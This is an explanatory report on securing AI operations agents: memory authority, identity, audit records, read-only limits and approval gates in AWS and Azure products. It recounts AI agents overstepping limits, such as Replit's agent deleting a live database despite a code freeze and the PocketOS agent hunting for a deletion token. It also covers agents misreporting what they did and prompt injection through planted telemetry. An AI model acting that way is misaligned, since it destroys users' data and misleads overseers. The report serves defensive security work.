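*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls the loss in the third step "authority collapse". The system keeps a claim but drops the information about who made it and what it may be used for. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that had followed. But a model assigned the labels when it saved each memory, and it can assign the wrong one.

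*SAFE-Mem* (2026) sets the rule that a memory should carry no more authority than its source had. When several people share an agent's memory, what one person says carries authority only over that person, though the agent may still repeat it. In May, the agent could have told the administrator that a junior engineer had mentioned turning off the stock check during the March sale. The administrator would probably have asked somebody before turning the check off again.

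Microsoft's remedy is to use the caller's role to determine which memories a session can read or change. Microsoft also says ordinary users can chat without modifying the agent's shared behaviour, yet Standard Users can upload documents to the agent's knowledge base and create scheduled tasks. Microsoft's scheme may treat a document as information rather than behaviour, but a model may not distinguish between the two. The shop could have had the same trouble in May if the junior engineer had uploaded a page of notes.

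### Narrowing the caller's authority

Microsoft's general rule is that the environment may narrow a caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. If each set below contains the actions that somebody or something permits, the rule amounts to

$$A_{\text{session}} = A_{\text{caller}} \cap A_{\text{environment}}$$

A session can do only what both the caller and the environment permit, so it can never do more than the caller could. A junior engineer who can't restart the database can't get the agent to restart it, however trusted the agent is. An administrator who can restart it may still be unable to do so through the agent, because the company has left restarts out of that environment. AWS session policies combine permissions in the same way.

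The rule has to hold each time one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the task was read-only. The finance system receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the program that called it, but not the user's original request, which was only for a summary. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore requires every step's authority to trace back to a grant by a human.

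Limiting an agent to the permissions of the person it acts for is harder when an alert starts the work, because no person made the request. Someone with the necessary authority has to decide in advance what the agent may do in response to each kind of alert, and the company has to treat that decision as the upper limit. The rule can also slow down repairs. If a junior engineer is alone on call at night, an agent that can't exceed that engineer's permissions may have to wait for an administrator to wake up.

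If a person can't open a record in the normal application, the agent working for them shouldn't be able to open it either. Data should be filtered by that person's permissions before the model sees it, since the model can repeat whatever it has read. Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, give the same advice in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

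AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how this works for a database that the sales and finance departments share. The agent's own role has no access to the data. When a salesperson asks a question, the agent presents that person's signed login token to AWS and receives temporary credentials that give access only to the sales records and, in the example, last 15 minutes. If planted text causes the agent to request finance records, AWS refuses. Unlike Microsoft's agent, this one briefly holds credentials, but a thief could use them to read only what the salesperson could already read.

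AWS can't enforce the limit everywhere. In the same example, a document search relies on the agent's code to add a filter for the user's department. A bug in that code, or an attacker who could change the query, might remove the filter. AWS suggests separate document collections for stricter isolation.

Operations data is harder to divide by access rights than sales records. One error log may contain lines about payments, staff accounts and stock, with nothing to show who may read which. A strict filter could hide the line that explains the fault. The results of an investigation also need protection. In Azure SRE Agent, users with the Reader role can view conversations, so anything sensitive in the agent's replies to an administrator may be visible to people who couldn't have asked for it.

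### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can have its own identity, act on behalf of a particular user, or borrow an engineer's full permissions. In practice, a company may use more than one of these:

| Identity | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated agent identity | Works without a person present, with permissions that the company can set and review | Gives every caller the same reach unless another control limits it |
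| On behalf of a user | Ties the agent's access to one person's permissions | Needs a suitable person, and systems that support it |
| An engineer's full permissions | Works at once, with almost no setup | Exposes everything the engineer can change or delete |

Azure creates a dedicated identity for each agent. Customers choose either a Reader level, mainly for diagnosis, or a Privileged level, which lets the agent carry out approved actions directly. An agent with its own identity can start work at night, and the logs can show its actions separately from those of staff. But the identity needs permissions for every task that anyone might give the agent, which makes the agent a natural confused deputy. Those permissions also tend to grow. AWS warns that teams often add permissions as an agent gains tools and don't remove the old ones. Different teams' agents can also share a login. With AWS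 DevOps Agent, a company logs in to GitHub or Slack once for the whole account, and each team's agent uses that login to connect to particular repositories or channels.

The phrase "on behalf of" covers two different practices. In one, illustrated by an AWS example, the agent exchanges a salesperson's login for a token that works with Salesforce, a service for managing customer data. Salesforce then returns only the records that the salesperson may see. The user's permissions replace the agent's and are usually narrower. The user does not have to log in again, but the outside service must support the exchange.

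Azure SRE Agent uses on-behalf-of access to gain permissions that its own identity lacks. If an agent at the Reader level has to restart a program, it asks an administrator to lend it the necessary permission. Standard Users can't lend theirs. The agent goes back to its own identity after the operation. This avoids giving it permanent write access, but each such repair needs an administrator. During the operation, the agent has more authority than usual, so the administrator needs to know exactly what it will do.

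The easiest way to give a coding tool access on an engineer's own computer is to let it use the engineer's credentials. AWS says developers often give agents their administrator credentials or a shared role. These permissions are broad because the employer trusts the engineer to recognise a production database and leave it alone, but an agent with the same permissions might not.

When an engineer and an agent share a role, it can also be difficult to tell afterwards which of them made a change. AWS's managed MCP servers mark the calls that pass through them, and customers can search their logs for the mark if they have already switched on detailed logging for these calls. Commands that the agent sends directly don't carry the mark. If the security team restricts the shared role to control the agent, the engineer loses the same permissions.

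The web shop would do better to give the agent a dedicated identity that can read the data needed to handle night-time alerts, and on-behalf-of access for questions and repairs that staff request. It has little reason to let the agent use an administrator's full permissions, except perhaps in a test account with nothing valuable in it.

### Missing checks in Azure SRE Agent

Controls outside the model are still software and can have missing checks. On 6 August 2026, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2026-62830. According to the one-sentence description reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), missing authorisation in Azure SRE Agent let an "authorized attacker" gain higher privileges over a network. The term means someone who already had some legitimate access, and a low level of access was enough.

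Microsoft scored the flaw 9.9 out of 10. An attack would have been simple and needed no mistake by another user. The possible effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability were all high and could extend beyond the agent to other systems. The entry lists an official fix and rates working attack code as unproven.

The advisory doesn't identify the missing check. According to Callahan's August headline, the flaw was in the on-behalf-of flow. If that is right, the weakness was in the mechanism that lets the agent use an administrator's permissions. The flaw that Microsoft disclosed in April let outsiders watch the agent without an account. Exploiting this one required an account, but it also threatened the systems the agent could change.

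Another vulnerability, CVE-2026-69435, followed on 8 October with a score of 9.6. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-69435* (2026) classes it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request the attacker chooses. The request benefits from the server's position inside the network, so this is a confused deputy in ordinary code and doesn't require a language model. Again, an attacker needed only low-level access, and Microsoft issued an official fix.

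Azure SRE Agent had three flaws disclosed in a year, so a company can't assume an external control will work just because it is external. Once Microsoft adds a missing check, though, it applies to every request. The number of disclosed flaws isn't evidence that the agent is less secure than its competitors, because vendors differ in how hard they look for flaws and how much they publish.

### What an audit record must hold

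If the stock check turns out to be off one morning in May, the shop will want to know who asked for the change, under whose authority the agent made it, and on what evidence. A log entry saying that the agent's identity changed a setting at 03:12 answers none of these. A useful record needs at least:

- the person or alert that started the task;
- the identity and permissions the agent used, and any approval, with the approver's name;
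- the exact action, its target and the time;
- the telemetry, documents and memories the agent relied on, and where each came from;
- the checks that ran, with their results.

The harness should write these entries, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The agent must not be able to change them. In the May case, the fourth item matters most, because it would let someone trace the setting to the saved note, and the note to a conversation in March.

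*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tested how much such detail helps by running a recorder, built for a small harness, on 240 multi-step tasks. Half of the tasks had a planted fault, such as a memory that lost its source's limits or an approval that the agent used twice. A log of tool calls alone was enough to identify the step that caused the trouble in 20 of the 120 faulty runs (16.7%), while the full records were enough in 98.3%. That figure fell to 48.3% when the records lacked the links showing which input had led to which output, and to 65.0% when they instead lacked the authorisation records and the identifiers for restoring earlier states.

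The researchers chose faults that their recorder was designed to capture, so a real incident would probably be harder to trace. The comparison still shows that a list of commands is not enough to trace a fault, because many of the faults began before the agent called any tool, when it saved a memory or shortened a conversation.

AWS DevOps Agent produces two kinds of record, and an investigator would need both:

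| | Agent journal | CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The agent's investigation | Requests to the agent, logged in the customer's AWS account |
| What it contains | Each reasoning step and action, and chat messages from the investigation page | The request, who made it, when, and from which IP address |
| Question it answers best | What did the agent do, and on what evidence? | Who asked? |

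CloudTrail could show that an administrator started the session in May, but an investigator would look in the journal for the note about the stock check. The agent cannot alter the journal, which protects the record, but statements in it may still be false. Tool results are firmer evidence than the reasoning steps, which the model wrote and which, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", may not give the real cause of an action.

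Microsoft says Azure SRE Agent's logs include the input and output of each tool call, approvals and rejections, and whether the agent handled an incident autonomously or under review. Events from the same request share a trace number. The fields common to all events identify the agent and the conversation but not the person who made the request, so an investigator may have to find that person through the conversation. A separate Activity Log covers operations on the agent's own cloud resources, such as deleting the agent.

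Even a complete record helps only after the event. The shop can use it to restore the setting, find other sessions that used the same note and correct the memory. The record can also trigger alarms, which AWS recommends for deletions and permission changes. But an alarm based on the log goes off only after a deletion has been logged, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

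## Read-only access: what it prevents and what it leaves open

Read-only access is permission to inspect systems and data but not to change them. The web shop's agent found the checkout bug without changing anything, so read-only access looks like an easy way to rule out a deletion like the one at PocketOS. But engineers and vendors use "read-only" for three different arrangements:

| What makes the agent "read-only" | What happens if the model requests a deletion | How a change can still happen |
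|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to change anything | The harness runs the request if it has a suitable tool and credential | The model ignores or misreads the instruction |
| A tool set without write commands | The harness has no tool that can run it | A more general tool, such as a shell, can make the same change |
| Credentials that cannot write | The database or cloud provider refuses it | The agent finds a more powerful credential |

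A company can use all three together. The danger is that a company with only the instruction will assume it has the protection of the other two.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for people who run software businesses called SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a browser-based service whose AI agent writes programs. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days with the agent on an app for a database of business contacts, and had then told it to "freeze" the code, which meant that nothing should be changed. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Dhaka Stream reports that the database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

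The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) quotes another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". But the freeze existed only as text for the model to read. The agent still had access to the production database, and evidently nothing between the agent and the database checked whether a freeze was in force.

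Lemkin had already seen warning signs, and in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he describes returning to Replit that morning "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes".

The agent's later statements were no more reliable. It told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, but The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, and Replit did recover the data. The agent also said it had "panicked", and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes it as saying it had made a "catastrophic error in judgment". Like the PocketOS agent's confession, these statements are poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

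Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and acknowledged the problem with code freezes. Geeks Around Globe lists two fixes, separate databases and safer rollback. If Replit gives an agent a separate database for developing an app, the agent can't delete live records by mistake, even if it ignores a freeze. Rollback only helps repair the damage. Operations AI has to investigate production, so a company can't keep it separate in the same way and must instead restrict what it can do in the live system.

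Instructions still have some value. In Shah's experiment, most models rarely ran planted commands when told only to report their findings, but a single failure can delete a database.

### Limiting tools or credentials

Limiting the tools works better because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. If the harness offers only a log search, a metrics query and a list of releases, the model can write a request to delete the orders table, but the harness can't run it. This protection depends on how narrowly each tool is defined. A tool named "query database" may also run deletions, and a shell can run almost any command.

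With read-only credentials, the system that holds the data blocks changes to it. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* recommends this for Amazon's Kiro. Kiro's own settings can restrict its tools, but the guide uses AWS permissions instead because that boundary "doesn't depend on LLM behavior". Kiro normally works with a read-only role and gets more permissions only when it needs them, much as the Unix command sudo gives a user administrator rights for one command. This protects the account only if Kiro can't switch to the stronger role by itself.

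A read-only credential limits only the requests that use it. The PocketOS agent searched for a token that would let it delete a volume, and found one. If the shop gives its agent a read-only role but leaves an administrator's key in a file the agent can open, the agent effectively has administrator access too.

### The argument for read-only defaults

AWS uses read-only tools as one of DevOps Agent's defences against prompt injection. The argument, which covers mistakes equally well, is:

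1. The agent can affect other systems only through its tools.
2. None of its tools can change a resource.
3. Therefore nothing the model writes can change the customer's infrastructure, whether it results from an error or from a stranger's planted text.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the model's quality and would hold even for a model that believed every false log entry. This is valuable given how much planted text the filters missed in tests. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a security lead has to check whether they are true of the company's own setup.

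Custom tools can make the second premise false. According to AWS's *What's new*, a customer can connect up to 500 MCP tools to one Agent Space, the workspace where a team sets up its agent's accounts and connections. The limit was 40 until 19 May 2026. AWS tells customers to make sure these tools can only read, but few teams will test 500 tools one by one. Since June, the agent has also been able to call remote agents as tools. If the web shop connects a supplier's agent that can change stock levels, its own agent's read-only role in AWS won't prevent those changes.

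AWS makes an exception for opening tickets and support cases. These are small changes, but people and programs react to tickets. If the shop had a rule that restarted the checkout program whenever an urgent payment ticket arrived, its "read-only" agent could cause a restart by opening such a ticket.

Someone may also carry out the agent's bad advice. An engineer might, for example, install the vulnerable older software that planted telemetry led agents to recommend in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment. The company then relies on the engineer to check the diagnosis, which is better than no check, but perhaps only slightly better if the engineer is tired and working at night. AWS has let programming tools and other agents connect to DevOps Agent since June, so a coding agent with permission to release software could also receive the diagnosis and act on it.

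The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that the agent can't directly change AWS resources with its built-in tools. That restriction would still have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

### What AWS DevOps Agent can read

When a customer activates the agent through AWS Support, AWS attaches a policy called AIDevOpsAgentAccessPolicy to the agent's role. This is a managed policy, a list of permissions that AWS writes and updates for everyone who uses it.

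The AWS (2026) user guide lists hundreds of permissions in the policy as of around May 2026. The agent could search logs, inspect servers and networks, and read the rules that set who can do what in the account. In DynamoDB, an AWS database, it could see that an orders table existed and how the shop had set it up, but it could not read the orders. It could also read the settings of Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand, and developers sometimes leave passwords in those settings.

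The agent can also inspect programs running on Kubernetes, software for managing containers across many machines. According to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, the agent does this through a view-only policy, which customers can limit to particular namespaces (named divisions of a Kubernetes system).

The default policy has grown quickly. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, compared all the versions up to that month:

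| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 March | First version |
| 2 | 23 April | Wider access to database performance data; service quotas |
| 3 | 7 May | Wider access to cost data |
| 4 | 11 May | None |
| 5 | 1 June | Security findings; resources affected by AWS faults |
| 6 | 6 June | The agent's own stored files; wider access to resilience data |
| 7 | 24 June | Detected threats, known vulnerabilities, user names, results of commands run on servers |
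| 8 | 26 June | 14 actions on the data catalogue; certificates; cost reports |
| 9 | 2 July | More of the data catalogue; dedicated network connections |

That makes eight updates in 14 weeks, and Takayama lists no removals. Each addition could help with some investigation, but since version 7 the agent has been able to read a list of the customer's known security weaknesses, which would be just as useful to an intruder. A security lead who reviewed the policy in March would have approved much less access than the agent had in July.

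The policy also includes write actions. Version 7 moved them into a separate section, whose name suggests that they concern AWS's own AI operations service and not the customer's servers.

### AWS's own limit on the agent

AWS also restricts the agent separately from the customer's role. According to AWS's *Document history*, the company first documented this guardrail on 7 May 2026 and applies it through a session policy, a temporary restriction that narrows a role's permissions for one session. The agent's permissions are then

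$$P_{\text{agent}} = (P_{\text{default}} \cup P_{\text{added}}) \cap G$$

where *P*<sub>default</sub> is the default policy, *P*<sub>added</sub> is whatever else the customer allows, and *G* is the set of actions that the guardrail permits. An action has to be in the customer's role and in *G*.

Suppose an engineer at the web shop is tired of permission errors and gives the agent's role full administrator access. The agent can now do everything in *G*. It still can't delete the orders table, because deletion isn't in *G*. But the engineer has also enabled every optional read that AWS supports, probably without meaning to, so even with the guardrail in place, the mistake puts the shop's secrets at much greater risk than its systems.

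Those optional reads cover the data that the default policy leaves out. By the end of July, customers could let the agent:

- open files in S3, AWS's file storage;
- read items in DynamoDB tables;
- read parameters, the stored settings that programs load when they start;
- decrypt protected data;
- run queries with Athena, a service that searches stored files as if they were a database;
- read individual log records and messages in AWS support cases.

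The list grew from five services in June to eight in July. AWS made it much longer on 5 August, when the guardrail began permitting every action in AWS's general ReadOnlyAccess policy, as well as decryption and starting and stopping Athena queries. According to AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess*, that policy dates from 2015 and had reached version 185 by May 2026. Customers still have to add the permissions they want to the agent's role.

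Some of these reads can affect availability. A DynamoDB scan, for instance, reads a whole table. If the shop pays for a fixed amount of database capacity, a large scan during a sale could slow the checkout even though it changes no data.

### A query that could not save its answer

On 31 July 2026, Takayama published a test of the guardrail. Takayama gave the agent's role full administrator access and asked the agent to count the events in a table of CloudTrail logs. The agent took these steps:

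1. It listed the databases and found one.
2. It listed the tables in that database and found the CloudTrail logs.
3. It looked up where Athena saves its results.
4. It started a query to count the events.
5. It checked on the query 24 times, while Athena scanned about 6.25 GB of data in about 68.5 seconds.
6. Athena tried to save the count as a file in S3. AWS refused, and the query failed.

The administrator role would have allowed the file, so the refusal is good evidence that AWS enforces a limit of its own. But the test covered only one refused action, and Takayama wasn't trying to get around the guardrail, so it doesn't show how well the limit would resist an attacker.

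In June, the guardrail had stopped the same request at an earlier step, when the agent tried to read the data catalogue, which lists databases and tables. Takayama attributes the improvement to version 9 of the default policy. That may not be the whole explanation, because the user guide from around May already lists permission to read databases and tables in the catalogue. The guardrail may have had a separate list that AWS updated later. If so, a customer can't tell from the policy alone what the agent can do and has to test it, as Takayama did.

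Counting records is normally considered reading, but Athena has to store the result, which is a write. AWS could allow writes to a single results folder, which would put very little at risk, but Takayama thinks it may be reluctant to allow any writes. AWS had announced on 1 June that the agent could use Athena to search very large logs, so the problem may not affect every setup.

Takayama suggests using the agent's sandbox instead. This is an isolated Linux environment, in preview since 23 July, where the agent can write and run code. AWS restricts the sandbox to read-only calls and, by default, to network connections with AWS's own services. The agent could count the events there without saving anything to S3. But it would have to read the records, whereas Athena would have returned a single number. Refusing a harmless write can therefore lead an agent to take in more data.

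### Why reading is enough for a leak

Read-only access protects the integrity of data far better than its confidentiality. An agent needs write permission to damage a database table, but it can leak the table if it can read it and send the data somewhere. An agent with read-only access usually has several ways to send data out.

A secret is exposed as soon as the agent reads it. If the web shop's agent opens a file containing the payment provider's key, the shop should replace the key, even though nobody has changed anything.

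An agent with read-only access may still be able to change data if it can read a password. One of the parameters the agent is allowed to read could be the password for the orders database. AWS's guardrail restricts the agent's requests to AWS, but a database usually checks passwords itself. If the shop has also connected a custom tool that accepts a database password, the agent can use that tool to change the orders.

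Read-only access does prevent a leak, though, when the data could get out only through a write. Suppose a stranger sends the shop a support request with planted text that tells the agent to post the payment key as a reply. The stranger can see only the replies to that request. If the agent's credentials don't let it post replies, the key can't reach the stranger this way. Something similar happened by accident in Takayama's test, where Athena read 6.25 GB but the agent never received the answer because Athena couldn't save it.

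This protection works only if the agent can't write anywhere the stranger can read. The shop's agent may be unable to post replies but still able to open a ticket, so the shop would have to check whether customers can see new tickets.

### Narrowing what the agent can read

Since reading is the main remaining risk, the shop should decide what the agent needs to read. Only the permission policies limit what the agent can reach. AWS's map of the customer's systems is a poor guide to that access. AWS warns that the agent may have access to resources the map doesn't show, and that the map may show resources the agent can't inspect.

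Customers can narrow those policies in several ways:

| Limit | Example at the web shop | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The agent can read logs and server settings but not files in S3 | The cause may be in a service that the shop left out |
| Name | The agent can read only functions whose names start with "checkout-" | Developers have to keep to the naming scheme |
| Tag | The agent can read only resources labelled "production" | Anyone who can change the labels can change the agent's access |
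| Region | The agent can read only from the two regions the shop uses | A forgotten system elsewhere stays invisible |

To restrict what the agent can read, the shop has to replace the role's default policy with its own or add rules that explicitly refuse certain reads. Adding a narrow policy is not enough because, in the formula above, added permissions join the default ones. A rule that allows the agent to read the checkout's logs restricts nothing if the default policy already allows it to read all logs. After changing the policy, the shop should test it by asking the agent for something forbidden, because some AWS actions don't support limits by name or tag.

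AWS has no single permission that excludes personal data or passwords, so the shop has to store this data separately. It could keep buyers' records in one set of files and technical settings in another, and give the agent's role access only to the settings. It could also encrypt buyers' files with a separate key that the agent isn't allowed to use. The agent then couldn't read the files even if somebody later gave it access to all of S3. Logs are harder to separate because one record can mix technical details with personal ones, as with the buyer's address in the error log.

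AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a guide for companies that run agents, recommends starting with no permissions and adding only what each task needs. It also suggests generating a policy from records of what the agent has used. That suits an agent that repeats the same job, but one that investigates different faults may need permissions it has never used. For example, an agent that has spent six months investigating slow pages may never have needed to read network settings, so it would lack that permission if the network failed.

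The same guide recommends a permission boundary, which limits what a role can do even if someone changes its policies. The shop could use one so that new permissions AWS adds to the default policy have no effect until someone at the shop raises the limit. The guide also suggests reviewing permissions every quarter. A customer who did so in late March and late June 2026 could have gone seven updates without a review, so the boundary is probably the better protection for a policy that changes this often.

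Every limit on access makes some faults harder to diagnose. AWS warns that narrow access can hide a cause in supporting systems, such as a network or a shared database. For the connection bug, the web shop's agent needed metrics, logs, traces, a list of releases and the changed code, but no buyers' orders. The shop could begin with those five sources and let an engineer add others for a single investigation, as long as somebody removes the extra access afterwards.

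### Write actions since August 2026

Descriptions of DevOps Agent as unable to change AWS resources are out of date. Its built-in tools could not make changes, apart from tickets and support cases, until 25 August 2026, when AWS added optional write actions. These are off by default and need a person's approval. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* shows that the company created the permission policy for them on 23 June, while the product was still read-only.

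A customer whose agent can't change anything in AWS may still have given it permission to change code in a connected service such as GitHub. AWS offered GitHub connections with write access from 20 May, and in November it documented wider actions in GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty. By December, some of AWS's documentation also called the product AWS Ops Agent, so a security lead looking for its current limits may have to search under both names.

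## Gated execution: what an approval covers

AWS's agent can now make changes, but only after a person approves them. An approval gate like this lets a company use an agent for repairs without trusting it to act alone. At the web shop, the agent might trace the slow pages to the checkout bug at two in the morning, propose going back to yesterday's version, and wait for the on-call engineer's answer. Whether the gate makes the shop any safer depends on three premises:

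1. Every consequential action passes through the gate.
2. The approver can tell a good action from a bad one.
3. What runs is what the approver accepted.

The gate has to catch every action, because an engineer can't refuse one that never reaches them. The engineer has to be willing to refuse requests, since the gate does little good if they accept them all. The harness also has to run what the request described, or the engineer will have approved a different change from the one it makes.

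### Actions that never reach the gate

Azure SRE Agent has a setting called a run mode. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and an administrator chooses Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change at once and reports afterwards. According to Microsoft's documentation from June 2026, Review is the default for a new agent.

The Approve and Deny buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a server. Even in Review mode, the agent can send an email, post to Microsoft Teams or query an outside data source without approval. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* adds that the agent can start GitHub Actions workflows, which many companies use to release software. If the web shop connected its release workflow, the agent might be able to put a new version live without anyone approving it. Customers can add their own checks before or after particular tool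 calls, but they have to know that the buttons don't cover these actions.

The default also changes when a customer automates work. Customers choose a mode for each scheduled task and each incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a kind of alert. According to Microsoft's June documentation, both start as Autonomous, and the agent-wide Review setting applies only to plans and tasks without a mode of their own. A plan for production alerts is therefore Autonomous unless the customer changes it, although the same documentation recommends Review for production incidents.

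The agent's permissions make this less dangerous at first. A new agent can only read, and if it lacks permission for a change, it asks an administrator to lend theirs, even in Autonomous mode:

| Run mode | Agent can't make the change itself | Agent has permission to make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Asks an administrator to lend permission | Asks an administrator to approve |
| Autonomous | Asks an administrator to lend permission | Makes the change at once |

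With both defaults in place, a person decides on each change. Suppose the shop's administrator gets tired of lending the agent permissions and gives it a role that can restart servers. The agent can now restart them without asking under every plan still set to Autonomous, although nobody decided to remove the gate.

By August, Microsoft's account of the redesign described a stricter rule, under which every change needs a person's approval and the agent can't delete anything. The ban on deletions matches the June documentation, which lists delete and remove commands as always blocked, along with all commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets. The approval requirement doesn't match, since Autonomous mode makes changes without approval. Microsoft may have changed the product over the summer, or it may have been describing how it runs its own agent. A customer should open each plan to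 see its mode, then try a harmless change in a test environment.

Blocking delete commands doesn't block every change that destroys data. If the shop's agent shortened how long backups are kept, Azure would remove the older backups without a delete command from the agent. Microsoft also lists giving someone a new role as a change the agent can make, if the agent's identity has permission.

A gate can also miss an action when the agent has another way to get the same result, as when Azure SRE Agent deallocated the virtual machine. When Microsoft reviews an agent platform, it now asks whether a different tool could have the same effect. The shop could do this by listing outcomes, such as "the database stops" or "someone gains access", instead of commands, and looking for every tool that could cause each one.

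Gates in other products have similar gaps. AWS FinOps Agent, a preview product that analyses cloud costs, can create and comment on Jira tickets and post to Slack. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, whether it needs approval depends on the action and how the action started.

Users also create gaps in the approval process. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These users were writing code, often on their own computers, but an on-call engineer who gets too many approval requests has the same reason to switch the prompts off. A company can prevent this by not letting individual engineers change the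 setting.

### What the approver can see

In Microsoft's example of an approval request, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use in a production program. The agent investigates and recommends a restart, citing three pieces of evidence: memory has been climbing since 1:30, nobody has released anything recently, and a restart resolved a similar problem in January. Two buttons appear below the evidence.

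This is a reasonable case for a restart, but the agent selected all of the evidence. The request doesn't show whether customers are in the middle of paying, or what the agent found and left out. The January incident is also the kind of evidence that misled the agent when it deallocated a virtual machine with two checks missing.

In the example, the engineer approves the restart, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. But a restart frees memory whatever the cause, so the fall doesn't confirm the diagnosis. A restart would also appear to fix the web shop's slow pages until the connections ran out again.

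A false diagnosis can look as convincing as a true one if the agent adds accurate details to it, as often happened in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment. An engineer who checked one of these details would find it correct and might then trust the rest. It is more useful to check whether the details support the repair. For example, the pages could be slow and the database recently updated without the update being the cause.

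Agents also give bad advice when nobody has attacked them. Sandro and Tobi, who write a newsletter about AWS, tested the AWS DevOps Agent and found it good at investigating, but after one test they warned readers not to follow its recommendations blindly.

The best published figures on how people handle approval requests come from coding. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

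The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is habituation, in which people who have approved dozens of harmless requests stop reading new ones closely.

An on-call engineer might do much better than 13.6%, because the testers worked in a study environment with no project of their own to lose, whereas the engineer would face the consequences of a deleted database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the automatic alternative to these prompts. But the engineer could also do worse, since the testers knew they were being evaluated and had not just been woken up. The fall from 17% to 5% is probably more useful for operations, because it suggests that approval is a better safeguard when the engineer gets two requests a night rather than sixty.

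There is less evidence about what helps reviewers. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way. Reviewers may therefore do a better job with one request for a planned repair than with ten requests for its separate commands.

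The content of the approval request should matter too, though nobody seems to have measured how much. AWS's agent shows the exact operation, the resource it would change and the steps for undoing it, so the engineer can at least see how bad a mistake would be. The harness could add facts that the agent didn't choose, such as the number of payments in progress and the result of every required check.

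### AWS's directed actions

AWS's write actions show how a provider can tie an approval to the change that follows it. AWS calls them directed actions, meaning operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. To use them in an AWS account, the customer must switch the feature on and give the agent a separate action role in that account.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature three days after its release and quoted AWS's guide to it. After a person approves an action, the agent's permissions are

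$$P_{\text{run}} = (R \cap L \cap S) \setminus D$$

where *R* is what the action role allows, *L* is AWS's list of supported actions, *S* is the session policy for this one approval, and *D* is the set of operations AWS always refuses. Without approval, the agent can't change anything this way.

The role does little to narrow what an approval covers. AWS's ready-made policy for it allows every action, including deletion, on every resource, except in nine services that manage identities and accounts, where it allows only eight read actions. AWS's guide describes the role as a ceiling, and customers can lower it by writing their own policy.

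AWS writes a new session policy for each approved action, and the policy covers only the operation and resources that the person approved. If the shop's engineer approves a change to one network setting, the temporary credential can't be used to stop the database, even though the role would allow it. AWS builds the session policy only from its list of supported actions, so no approval can add an action outside that list.

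Three kinds of operation stay blocked even if the role allows them and a person approves:

| Operation | Example at the web shop | AWS's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a resource | Deleting the orders table | A person should do this with their own credentials |
| Changing a permission boundary | Raising the limit on the agent's own role | The boundary is there to restrict the agent |
| Passing a role to another resource | Starting a server that has an administrator's role | The agent could gain access indirectly through that server |

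The ready-made policy already blocks changing boundaries and passing on roles, because it excludes the service that handles both. For customers who use that policy, the refusal therefore matters most for deletion. PocketOS lost its data to a single deletion request, and AWS's rule would have required the agent to leave that step to a person.

### One blocked repair and one completed repair

Takayama tried directed actions on two faults from an AWS demonstration. One fault involved removing the firewall rule that let an application connect to its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan to restore the rule, but when Takayama told it to carry out the plan, AWS blocked the change because the operation wasn't on the list of supported ones.

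In the other fault, servers had lost their connection to the internet through a gateway. The agent proposed adding a route, asked for approval, and made the change after Takayama pressed the button. The new route appeared in the AWS console and the application recovered.

| | Restoring the firewall rule | Adding the network route |
|---|---|---|
| Does the role allow it? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it on AWS's supported list? | No | Yes |
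| Is it an operation AWS always refuses? | No | No |
| Did approval matter? | No, because the list excluded it | Yes, the agent waited for it |
| Result | Blocked | Completed |

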